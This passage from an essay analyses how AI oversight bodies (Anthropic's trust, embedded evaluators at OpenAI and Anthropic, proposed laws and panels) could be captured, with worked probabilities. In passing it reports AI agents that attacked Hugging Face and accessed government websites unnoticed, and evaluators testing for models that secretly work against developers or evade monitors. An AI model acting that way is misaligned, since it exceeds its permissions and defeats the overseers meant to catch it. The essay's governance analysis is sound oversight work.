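Both could be true. Somebody had to appoint the first trustees, and founders who wanted a check on themselves had a reason to choose demanding ones. The founders' direct influence has also faded, because only Shah remains from the original group. But existing trustees must approve each new one, in a chain that leads back to Anthropic's board. If the first group shared a blind spot or a high opinion of the company, it could pass this on unintentionally. Although Dario Amodei didn't appoint the Trust's directors, they also all count as co-opted under the measure from the research on company boards,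 because they joined while he was chief executive.

Mowshowitz objects instead that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The original trustees included Christiano, an alignment researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The four in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Bernanke should know how an independent committee resists political pressure, and Stubbs has led large scientific projects. Trustees with these backgrounds probably need Anthropic's goodwill less than AI researchers who might want to work there, but they may find it harder to tell when the company's technical account of a model is incomplete.

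### Ben & Jerry's and directors who answer to nobody

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral researcher Idan Reiter worry less that trustees will be too close to the founders than that they will be accountable to no one. Fried and Reiter call such trustees "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors can't replace them, and nobody can reward them for serving the mission well because nobody can measure how much a company benefits humanity. They may therefore harm both investors and their own mission.

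Their precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board with independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about 20 years the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

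Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. Ben & Jerry's has kept its independent directors, and ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry’s appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance* describes how it used an outside recruitment agency to find three of them.

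Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman as the second failure of this kind. They consider Anthropic much less exposed because it has what they call a "kill switch", which lets stockholders get rid of the Trust. But they wrote this in May 2026, before the founders received their 50.1%. Investors who wanted to use the switch might now have to persuade the founders first.

Two failures are a small sample, and OpenAI's is a doubtful example because the company's own review found that the dismissal wasn't about safety. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. More importantly, harming investors is not evidence of capture. The Ben & Jerry's directors defied Unilever, the company with the most reason to want their cooperation. They lost because Unilever had kept control of operations and finance and could act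 without them. Anthropic's trustees have a similar weakness, because they control who sits on the board but not what the company releases.

Many other scholars have the opposite fear, that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter cite Roberto Tallarita of Harvard, who argued that even creative governance structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive, and Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir, who expect directors without shareholder backing to have largely symbolic influence. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little and that the kill switch makes this more likely. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help society much, because other companies would take the profits that those companies gave up.

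Anthropic justifies the Trust by arguing that ordinary company law makes directors accountable to stockholders, while the public bears many of the risks of AI and has no contract through which to object. The company calls the Trust an experiment and wrote in 2023 that it wasn't ready to recommend that others adopt it. Anthropic now publishes an annual assessment of its progress. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, which gives outsiders at least some basis for judging the trustees.

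*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the Trust's designers, explains that the company can enforce the trust agreement against the trustees in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Both might gain financially if the trustees neglected the public's interests. By contrast, California's attorney general can sue OpenAI's foundation without owning any shares.

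## Outside evaluators and proposed government oversight of AI companies

The committees that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their information about dangerous models from the companies themselves. In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises and examine the evidence directly. Each evaluating organisation has its own agreement with the company and writes its own report instead of voting with the others, so anyone who silences one still has to worry about the rest.

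### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. They received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

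In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Readers can't easily check this because, according to METR, Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, since it might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it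 listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4, while accepting that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy, though a reason not to publish the material, did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11.

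Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, and helping rivals build stronger models faster could be dangerous. But Anthropic, the company being evaluated, still decides which evidence the public sees. A reviewer independent of both Anthropic and METR could confidentially check whether the withheld evidence supports the conclusions, without giving it to competitors.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

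Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Organisation | What it examines | Access | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
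| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and staff, for six people over four months | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first assessment covers only that run |
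| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A handful of models, for six weeks | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. The people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI turned down and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

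The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models, so under these terms the public might never learn of a similar danger from a report. But Transluce will send its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. This gives the committee information that doesn't pass through OpenAI's management.

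Apollo's terms also try to limit redactions. OpenAI may not request one merely because the material is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The terms restrict Apollo more when it reports employees' statements. If an engineer mentions an ignored warning and Apollo finds no other evidence of it, OpenAI can prevent publication by declining to confirm it, and Apollo can then disclose only that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

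Delaying a report's publication may be justified, especially when the report describes a security flaw that others could exploit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. If the report comes out only after the decision it could have influenced, the delay protects the company more than the public.

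Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of organisations, though he thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had declined. An evaluator that hopes to be bought has a reason to please the buyer, but turning down that much money suggests Goodfire wasn't hoping for a sale.

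OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen only friendly organisations. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Transluce had recently discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed two US government websites, which OpenAI itself had failed to notice. Transluce made that discovery before the pilot placed its staff inside the company. Evaluators who can investigate from outside can still do some work if a company withdraws their access.

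### Dividing what overseers know

Having several evaluators might also make each one less worth capturing, as Laffont and Martimort argued of regulators in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). A regulator who discovers something damaging about a company can take a bribe to keep quiet, but the company would pay less to silence a regulator who knows only part of it.

Suppose a company is about to release a model with two weaknesses. Hiding both is worth $10 million to the company, but hiding only one is worth $2 million, because disclosing the other would still do most of the damage. A single evaluator who knows about both could charge up to $10 million to say nothing. This evaluator will stay honest only if reporting is worth at least that much to them in money, reputation or a clear conscience.

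Now suppose two evaluators know about one weakness each. If each expects the other to report, their silence is worth only $2 million to the company, so they have much less reason to stay silent. But if each expects the other to keep quiet, their silence is worth $8 million, because hiding both weaknesses is worth that much more than hiding one. As with buying votes in a committee, whether people give in depends largely on what they expect their colleagues to do.

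The theory fits government-appointed regulators who can obtain information without relying on the company's goodwill. OpenAI, however, divides the information among its assessors itself. It can see everything, while each assessor sees only what its agreement covers. Apollo might learn that a model tries to avoid control, and METR might learn that the monitors miss some kinds of misbehaviour, without either realising how dangerous the combination is. Dividing information makes it easier to prevent assessors from staying silent, but it can also leave none of them with enough information to raise the alarm.

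Giving several evaluators the same evidence avoids this problem. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of giving way to the company. If only one knows about a serious flaw, the company can keep it secret 20% of the time. If four know and any one can publish it, the company has to silence all four, which it would manage 0.16% of the time.

These figures change if the company can withhold evidence. If there is a 10% chance that it hides the flaw from every evaluator, the chance that the flaw stays secret is about 10% with four evaluators and 28% with one. Overlapping access still helps, but adding evaluators can't bring the risk below 10%, so they also need a right to the evidence that doesn't depend on the company.

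Evaluators may also become more cautious because they want to be invited back. Early in 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) disclosed that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also wrote that needing good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions and deserves credit for revealing pressures that outsiders couldn't have seen. But the report shows that dependence on access can influence an evaluator even if the company makes no payment or threat.

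In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, and that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic.

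Gyges is right about the legal weakness, but Anthropic has promised evaluators ongoing access, so removing METR after a critical report would be conspicuous. OpenAI's short pilots are easier to end quietly, because the company can decline to agree to another one. METR works at both companies, so it can compare them, but a bias in its methods or a wish to protect its access could affect oversight of both.

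*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators can examine a company and issue warnings but cannot stop it. The paper notes that bank supervision also began as an agreement among the banks before the law made it binding, and proposes a supervisor with the authority to stop AI companies. It also recommends that a named person, "not a committee", own each important decision inside a company, because responsibility can disappear among several members. Naming one person would let the public know whom to question, but would also let a captor know whom to approach. The proposal partly addresses this risk by requiring a record of who challenged the decision beforehand, which the outside supervisor would read.

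### How companies might influence the rules

A government could give evaluators a legal right to the evidence and give somebody the power to act on it. AI companies would then have a reason to influence the law itself. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies might do this. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

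| How companies might gain influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These were experts' opinions and didn't measure companies' influence. Later evidence gives little support to their fear that companies win by submitting more information, since Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than others in public consultations. There is more support for the concern about agenda-setting. Görgen recounts that Dario Amodei dined alone with President Trump on a Sunday in September and brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill the next day. This doesn't prove that Amodei got what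 he wanted or that his suggestions were bad for the public, but few critics of the industry have similar access to a president.

### The White House accord

On September 29, executives of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary and "morally binding" agreement with Trump at the White House. It encourages companies to control how they train models, to appoint a team that prevents unintended intrusions, and to hire an outside auditor whose report goes to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said each company's own board would serve as this committee. The agreement doesn't provide for any public authority to receive the reports or punish violations.

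In practice, the company hires the auditor and its directors decide what to do with the findings. Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so he largely decides who would judge an audit of the company. The research on co-opted directors suggests that boards elsewhere may not be much more demanding.

Trump also floated a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, with no defined members or powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they would fund and which would coordinate tests and incident reports. They compare it to the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the brokers' system works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies' authority would have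 no such supervisor. It might still catch problems at one company that rivals have a reason to expose, but it would be poorly placed to judge rules that all its founders want to weaken.

Supporters of self-regulation can argue that the companies understand the technology best and that voluntary standards can start sooner than a law. The government also still plays some role. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed several incidents, the White House said companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and called this "not optional".

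However, government pressure doesn't always favour caution. Austin describes how Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, was investigating several of the companies when Trump appointed him to a new task force that manages the government's relations with them. One official at the commission said that America needed to win the race "absolutely". An overseer who obeys the president could therefore push companies to move faster than they want to, so the White House could capture oversight as much as the industry could.

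### Amodei's plan and the bills

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed binding rules that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would give the government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. White describes this waiting period as a speed limit to keep humans in the loop.

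David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The usual argument is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller competitors. This argument is plausible for risk assessments and outside testing if they apply to small developers too. It fits the waiting period less well, because that would mainly delay the few companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would also have to show that the plan moves policy away from the public interest, not just that Anthropic might benefit. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Public opinion isn't always a good guide to the public interest, but this poll makes it harder to argue that only the companies want such rules.

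If the plan became law, Congress would have to decide whether a single official or a commission could block training. The choice would affect the risk of capture by companies much more than the risk of capture by the president, who since *Trump v. Slaughter* can probably dismiss commissioners as easily as a single director.

An earlier bill from Anthropic would have given the final decision to a court. The government could have blocked a model only by showing the court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress, in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

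A president appoints federal judges with the Senate's consent, but they serve for life and only Congress can remove them, so a single judge who hears such a case is more independent of the White House than any commission could now be. But judges can't start a case themselves. If the responsible officials decide not to sue, because a company has influenced them or the president wants faster progress, no judge will rule on the matter.

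A company that wants to release a dangerous model would thus have two ways to succeed. Suppose it has a 20% chance of dissuading the officials from suing and, independently, a 20% chance of misleading the judge if they do sue. The release would go ahead 36% of the time. If the company instead needed permission from both the officials and the judge before every release, its chance would fall to 4%. The draft's default of allowing a release unless the government proves an imminent danger therefore weakens the protection that an independent judge offers.

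An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets a stricter default by requiring developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a government testing programme before deploying them. The secretary of energy, a single official whom the president can dismiss at any time, would run the programme. Companies would find this oversight harder to avoid, but a president who wanted models released quickly could interfere with it more easily.

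| Proposal | Who decides | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company's board | Shareholders, and often in effect the chief executive |
| Amodei's plan | The government, for risky training | The president, if Congress gives the power to a federal agency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, but only if the government sues | The president and Senate, for life |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The secretary of energy, who runs the testing programme | The president, with the Senate's consent |

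Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators to be licensed. Licensing can exclude evaluators who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but it also lets whoever issues the licences keep out critics. Licensing wouldn't make evaluators independent if each company could still choose its favourite. Having a public body assign evaluators would address that problem more directly, although anyone seeking to capture the process could then try to influence the assignments.

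The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Overriding state laws could affect capture as much as the choice between an official and a court, because state officials are separate overseers whom neither the companies nor the president appoints. Federal banking regulators once sidelined state officials on mortgages in this way. In AI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware forced OpenAI to change its restructuring while the federal government was largely leaving the industry alone.

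## Designing an AI oversight body that is hard to capture

Suppose a country requires companies to get permission before releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable models of its time. It could let one official decide, or a panel of five. The panel could require three or four votes to approve a release. A developer would want to force an approval, a rival might want to block one, and a politician could want either.

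The table assumes, as before, that each person has an independent 20% risk of capture and that everyone who isn't captured votes against the captor. The last two columns add a 10% chance of common-cause capture, for example through the politician who appoints all the members. The percentages are invented, but they let us compare designs.

| Who decides | Captor forces an approval | Captor blocks one | Forces, with common cause | Blocks, with common cause |
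|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 20% | 28% | 28% |
| Five members, three votes needed | 5.8% | 5.8% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Five members, four votes needed | 0.7% | 26.3% | 10.6% | 33.6% |

Without a common cause, requiring a fourth vote lowers the risk of a forced approval by about 5 points and raises the risk of a block by about 20. If both kinds of captor are equally likely to try, the fourth vote is worth having only if a wrongful release does at least four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true of a dangerous model, especially if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers needed to run it), because nobody can recall them, while a company can apply again after a refusal.

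The four-vote rule can block safe models even when no one is trying to capture the panel. If honest members each independently judge a safe model correctly 80% of the time, the panel will reject 26% of safe models.

Reducing what the members have in common works better than raising the threshold. Under the three-vote rule, halving the common-cause risk to 5% lowers the chance of a forced approval to 10.5%, about as much as requiring a fourth vote does. It also makes blocking harder.

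Rachel Barkow's article *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010) looks for ways to design agencies that are hard to capture. Barkow argues that protecting officials from dismissal isn't enough when a well-organised industry faces a scattered public. She says designers should also consider where an agency's money comes from, who qualifies to run it, where its leaders work afterwards, and which other agencies share its powers.

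### Who chooses the members

Dividing the appointments among several people doesn't always help protect against common-cause capture. Suppose each appointer independently has a 10% chance of choosing people who will do what the captor wants, and each member chosen by the other appointers still has a 20% risk of being captured.

| Who appoints the five members | Captor forces an approval, three votes needed | Forces, four votes needed | Blocks, four votes needed |
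|---|---|---|---|
| One appointer | 15.2% | 10.6% | 33.6% |
| Three appointers, with two, two and one seats | 16.4% | 4.0% | 42.9% |
| Five appointers, with one seat each | 13.8% | 2.4% | 43.0% |

When three votes are enough, using three appointers makes capture slightly more likely. A captor who wins over an appointer with two seats needs only one more vote, and has more appointers to try. When approval takes four votes, five appointers cut the risk of a forced approval by more than three quarters. This arrangement also makes it easier to block approval, so it needs some other protection against vetoes.

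The appointers might be the head of government, the leader of the opposition, the highest court, the national academy of sciences and a group of regional governments. An American federal panel couldn't use this arrangement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that members of Congress may not appoint the people who enforce federal law.

American law has instead limited how many of a body's members can belong to one party. Barkow thinks these limits help because groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme, and because a member from the other party is more likely to publish a dissent. But *Paved in Good Intentions* points out that the laws don't define party membership, so a president can appoint the permitted number from one party and fill the remaining seats with independents who hold the same views. Letting the opposition choose its own members would prevent this, but it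 wouldn't prevent capture by a company with friends in both parties.

The law can also require members to have expertise. Barkow notes that the board overseeing nuclear weapons sites must consist of "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and that two of the five members of the board overseeing company auditors must be accountants. Such rules make it harder to appoint loyal amateurs, and they give a court a standard to check appointments against, as in the case of the vaccine committee. But a president can usually find experts who share the president's views. In AI, a strict requirement might also help developers, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that develop them. Requiring technical experience of only two members would leave room for people from safety engineering, auditing and law.

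### Terms and replacements

The evidence that staggered terms delay presidents' control of commissions is fairly good. Barkow cites research by Neal Devins and David Lewis on presidents who took over from the other party. Since the 1920s, such presidents had typically gained a party majority on independent commissions within 13 or 14 months, but Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20. Once they had a majority, the commissions generally followed their priorities.

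On a panel with five-year terms, one of which ends each year, a president who made every appointment would need between two and three years to fill three seats, and another year to fill a fourth. A four-vote rule therefore makes staggered terms more effective by adding a year to the wait. Early departures would shorten the wait, and the average presidential appointee leaves after about two years.

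None of this shows that staggered terms prevent capture by companies. They also delay a government elected to reform a captured panel. Surveys of more than 5,000 senior federal officials in 2014 and 2020 found little evidence that staggered terms, party balance and protection from dismissal make agencies nonpartisan.

Members should serve only one term. Barkow observes that officials who defy the president risk losing future appointments, so a member hoping for a second term has a reason to comply long before the first one ends. But members who can't be reappointed will think sooner about their next job, which may be at an AI company.

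Staggered terms also fail if the appointer can dismiss everybody, as American presidents probably can since *Trump v. Slaughter*. Even before that ruling, scholars disagreed about how much protection from dismissal had achieved. Cree Jones, Tyler Lindley and Thomas Smith, whose research is described in ProMarket's *Agency Independence*, found that this protection had surprisingly little effect historically but became much more important as politics grew polarised. Barkow had noted in 2010 that officials usually resigned when a president asked them to, even if the law protected them.

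As a substitute for this protection, anyone who replaces a member before that member's term was due to end could sit on the panel but not vote for the first six months. A president who replaced members to get a particular model approved would have to wait, perhaps until after the next model had appeared. But the rule would help a president who wanted to stop releases, because dismissing two members would leave only three votes. American judges might also decide that the waiting period unlawfully limits the president's power.

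AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* suggests a different substitute: rules that nobody can change for a fixed period. If the law set the required safety tests for a year at a time, new members would have to apply the existing tests until the year ended. But developers could learn to pass a fixed test without making their models safer, and AI can change a lot in a year. So the panel should be able to add tests during the year but not drop any.

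### The chair, the staff and the budget

Under the four-vote rule, giving the chair sole control of the agenda would raise a captor's chance of blocking an approval from 26.3% to 34.5%. Phillips proposes that commissions choose their chairs without the president's involvement and that other members get wider powers and larger offices of their own.

On this panel, the members would elect a chair each year, and any two members could schedule a vote or order staff to investigate. Someone who had captured two members could use that right to waste the staff's time, so the rules might limit how many requests each pair can make. There is good evidence that chairs dominate American commissions, but hardly any on whether such reforms would work.

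Whoever controls an oversight body's budget can put pressure on all its members at once. Barkow quotes Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 1990s, recalling that members of Congress repeatedly threatened to cut its budget if it regulated aggressively. Letting an agency send its budget request straight to Congress doesn't solve this, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission had that right and still went decades without a real increase.

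A compulsory fee on the industry would give the panel money that politicians can't easily withhold. But fees can lead to capture. Two American banking regulators were funded by fees from the banks and thrifts they supervised, and those institutions could switch to another regulator. Barkow argues that the two agencies overrode state consumer laws partly to attract and keep these institutions. An AI developer must therefore not be able to choose who reviews its model, and the fee should not depend on how many models the panel approves.

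Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, published a review of Barkow's article that contrasted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with the product safety commission. The commission had relied on the traditional protections and was notoriously ineffective, while the bureau, then new, had several of the features Barkow recommends. But those features didn't stop an acting director from halting most of the bureau's work in 2025, so protection from industry and Congress may do little against a president who can replace an agency's head.

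The panel's own staff should test each model and have a legal right to the developer's records, including failed tests. This is the most important feature if the main danger is that a developer misleads everyone. It also reduces the panel's need for friendly contact with companies. *Political Insulation, Information Exchange, and Interest Group Access* studied environmental agencies in American states and found that interest groups reported less access to agencies designed to be more insulated from politics. Less access could mean less pressure but also less information, so the panel would need to gather its own information.

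Other agencies can act if the panel's staff fail. Barkow recounts that the SEC didn't act against widespread abuses in mutual fund trading until New York's attorney general brought a case. The law that creates the panel should therefore leave state or regional officials free to sue developers.

### Conflicts of interest and later jobs

The votes of medical advisers suggest that financial ties can matter, so a member with a tie to the developer or a competitor should sit out the decision. But if one member of a five-person panel that needs four votes withdraws and nobody takes the seat, the other four must be unanimous, and the chance that a captor can block an approval rises from 26% to 59%. A rival could cause this deliberately, for example by funding a project at a member's university. The panel should fill the seat with a substitute drawn at random from a list of qualified people.

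A company can also reward a member with a job after they leave the oversight body. American law already restricts some of these moves. Barkow gives the example of Federal Reserve governors, who may not work for a member bank for two years after leaving office unless they have served a full term.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), the largest study of post-employment restrictions, used payroll records of 22 million federal employees. Senior officials may not contact their old agency about its business for a year after leaving. The law counts people as senior only if their basic pay reaches a certain level. In 35 agencies, unusually many employees earned just below that level. About 31% of the staff in those agencies were holding down their pay, by an average of $11,000, to avoid the ban. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the pattern appeared there only afterwards.

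This is convincing evidence that regulators think about their next job while still in office. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff, whose one-year lobbying ban also depends on their salary. A ban for the panel should therefore apply to every member and senior employee, whatever they earn.

It is harder to establish whether hoping for a job makes regulators lenient. In the federal data, the agencies where employees avoided the ban imposed 51% fewer paperwork rules than others, and their rules cost companies less. But these agencies also differ in their powers and the industries they supervise, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their controls may not account for every difference. Their model suggests that abolishing the one-year ban would increase leniency by 1.3% and recruitment by 0.1%. If that is right, the ban reduces leniency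 slightly and barely affects recruitment.

State utility commissions are a closer match for a five-member panel. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite Marc Law and Cheryl Long, who found that job restrictions had limited effects on commissioners. After states introduced them, electricity prices fell temporarily for industrial customers but didn't change for households and shops.

Some evidence points the other way. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business enforced the rules more strictly than their colleagues. Companies may value people who know the rules well, and a regulator can show that knowledge by bringing difficult cases. But ambitious people may be both stricter and more employable, so the finding doesn't prove that the prospect of a job makes regulators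 stricter.

However, an SEC lawyer can impress many possible employers, while a panel member who votes on a handful of frontier models deals with only a few very rich companies. If a developer's job offer is worth an extra $1 million a year for five years, a two-year ban that shortens the job to three years still leaves $3 million. Brezis and Weiss (1997) analyse public pay and the waiting period together in *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions*, since both affect how much a company must offer.

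A reasonable rule would bar members from working for AI developers or their main investors for two years after they leave, and pay their salary during that time, but let them work for universities and most other employers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly recommends that restrictions depend on the agency someone leaves and the job they take. The ban would make it harder for developers to influence members with job offers, but politicians could still offer them a judgeship or a place in government.

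### Written reasons and deadlocks

Every member should sign written reasons for voting yes or no. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model this makes a yes vote more expensive to buy, and it should do the same for a no vote. No experiment or field study in this literature has tested the idea directly. A captor can also use signed reasons to see how each member voted, which is the main argument for secret ballots. Signed reasons are still worth having on this panel, because researchers, courts and competitors could check them against the evidence.

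Dissents may alert the legislature less reliably than defenders of commissions hope. A study that Barkow cites found that partisanship accounted for about 75% of split decisions at the Federal Communications Commission. If members nearly always dissent along party lines, a dissent is poor evidence that something has gone wrong. It is much better evidence when a member breaks with the people who appointed them.

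The four-vote rule creates a problem when three members vote for a release and two vote against it. Allowing the release would defeat the purpose of requiring a fourth vote. Approving models automatically after a deadline would be even worse, because a developer could win approval by delivering its evidence late. But if the panel refused every release that got only three votes, two captured members could block anything.

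Making refusal the default does give the developer a reason to cooperate. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2019) discusses laws with a "hammer", a strict rule that takes effect if the regulator doesn't act. One of its examples is a 1984 American law that banned companies from putting many hazardous wastes in the ground unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by certain dates. The companies therefore needed the agency to finish its work.

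The panel could keep refusal as the default but, when it votes three to two for a release, pass the decision to a second panel. This would have three new members, drawn at random from a list that the five appointers didn't write, and would decide by majority within a month. If each member of both panels had an independent 20% risk of capture, a captor could force an approval 1.2% of the time and block one 7.9% of the time.

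The second panel removes most of the four-vote rule's weakness. It slightly helps a captor who wants an approval, because three captured members now get another chance. The panel works only if its members are hard for a captor to reach during the month they serve, and if enough qualified people have no ties to the first panel or the developer.

With five appointers who each have a 10% risk of capture, a captor could force an approval 3.6% of the time and block one 16.8% of the time. A single official with one such appointer would give way 28% of the time, whether the captor wanted an approval or a block. But if the developer also has a 5% chance of deceiving both panels, the risk of a forced approval rises to 8.4%. No voting rule can reduce that added risk, so a government with limited money should spend it first on the staff and their access.

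| Feature | Whom it hinders most | Whom it may help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five appointers | A captor who controls one appointer | Anyone who wants to block a release | Calculation only |
| Staggered single terms | A new government | An industry that has already captured the panel | Good on delaying presidents, none on industry |
| Waiting period for early replacements | A politician who wants an approval | A politician who wants to stop releases | None |
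| Shared agenda control | A captor who has won over the chair | Two members who want to waste staff time | Good on chairs' power, little on the remedy |
| Own staff, evidence and fees | Developers and hostile legislators | Developers, if they can choose their regulator | Case studies, with mixed results |
| Recusal with substitutes | Companies with ties to members | Few captors, if the draw is random | Moderate on ties, little on substitutes |
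| Two-year job ban | Developers | Politicians who can offer other posts | Large datasets, small and mixed effects |
| Signed reasons | Anyone with a weak case | A captor who pays for individual votes | Theory only |
| Second panel for three-to-two votes | Anyone who wants to block a release | A developer with three votes, slightly | Calculation only |

### A test for an existing body

A body with most of these features can still be captured, and one with few of them can do its job well. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) shows why capture is hard to identify, using the example of the American pipeline safety agency, which was criticized after a gas explosion killed seven people in California. The industry might have captured the agency, but the agency might also have lacked money, legal powers or competent staff, or the public might tolerate rare explosions because preventing them all would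 cost too much. Bagley adds that capture is a matter of degree, so a test can't simply sort bodies into captured and independent.

Six questions cover most of what an outsider can find out.

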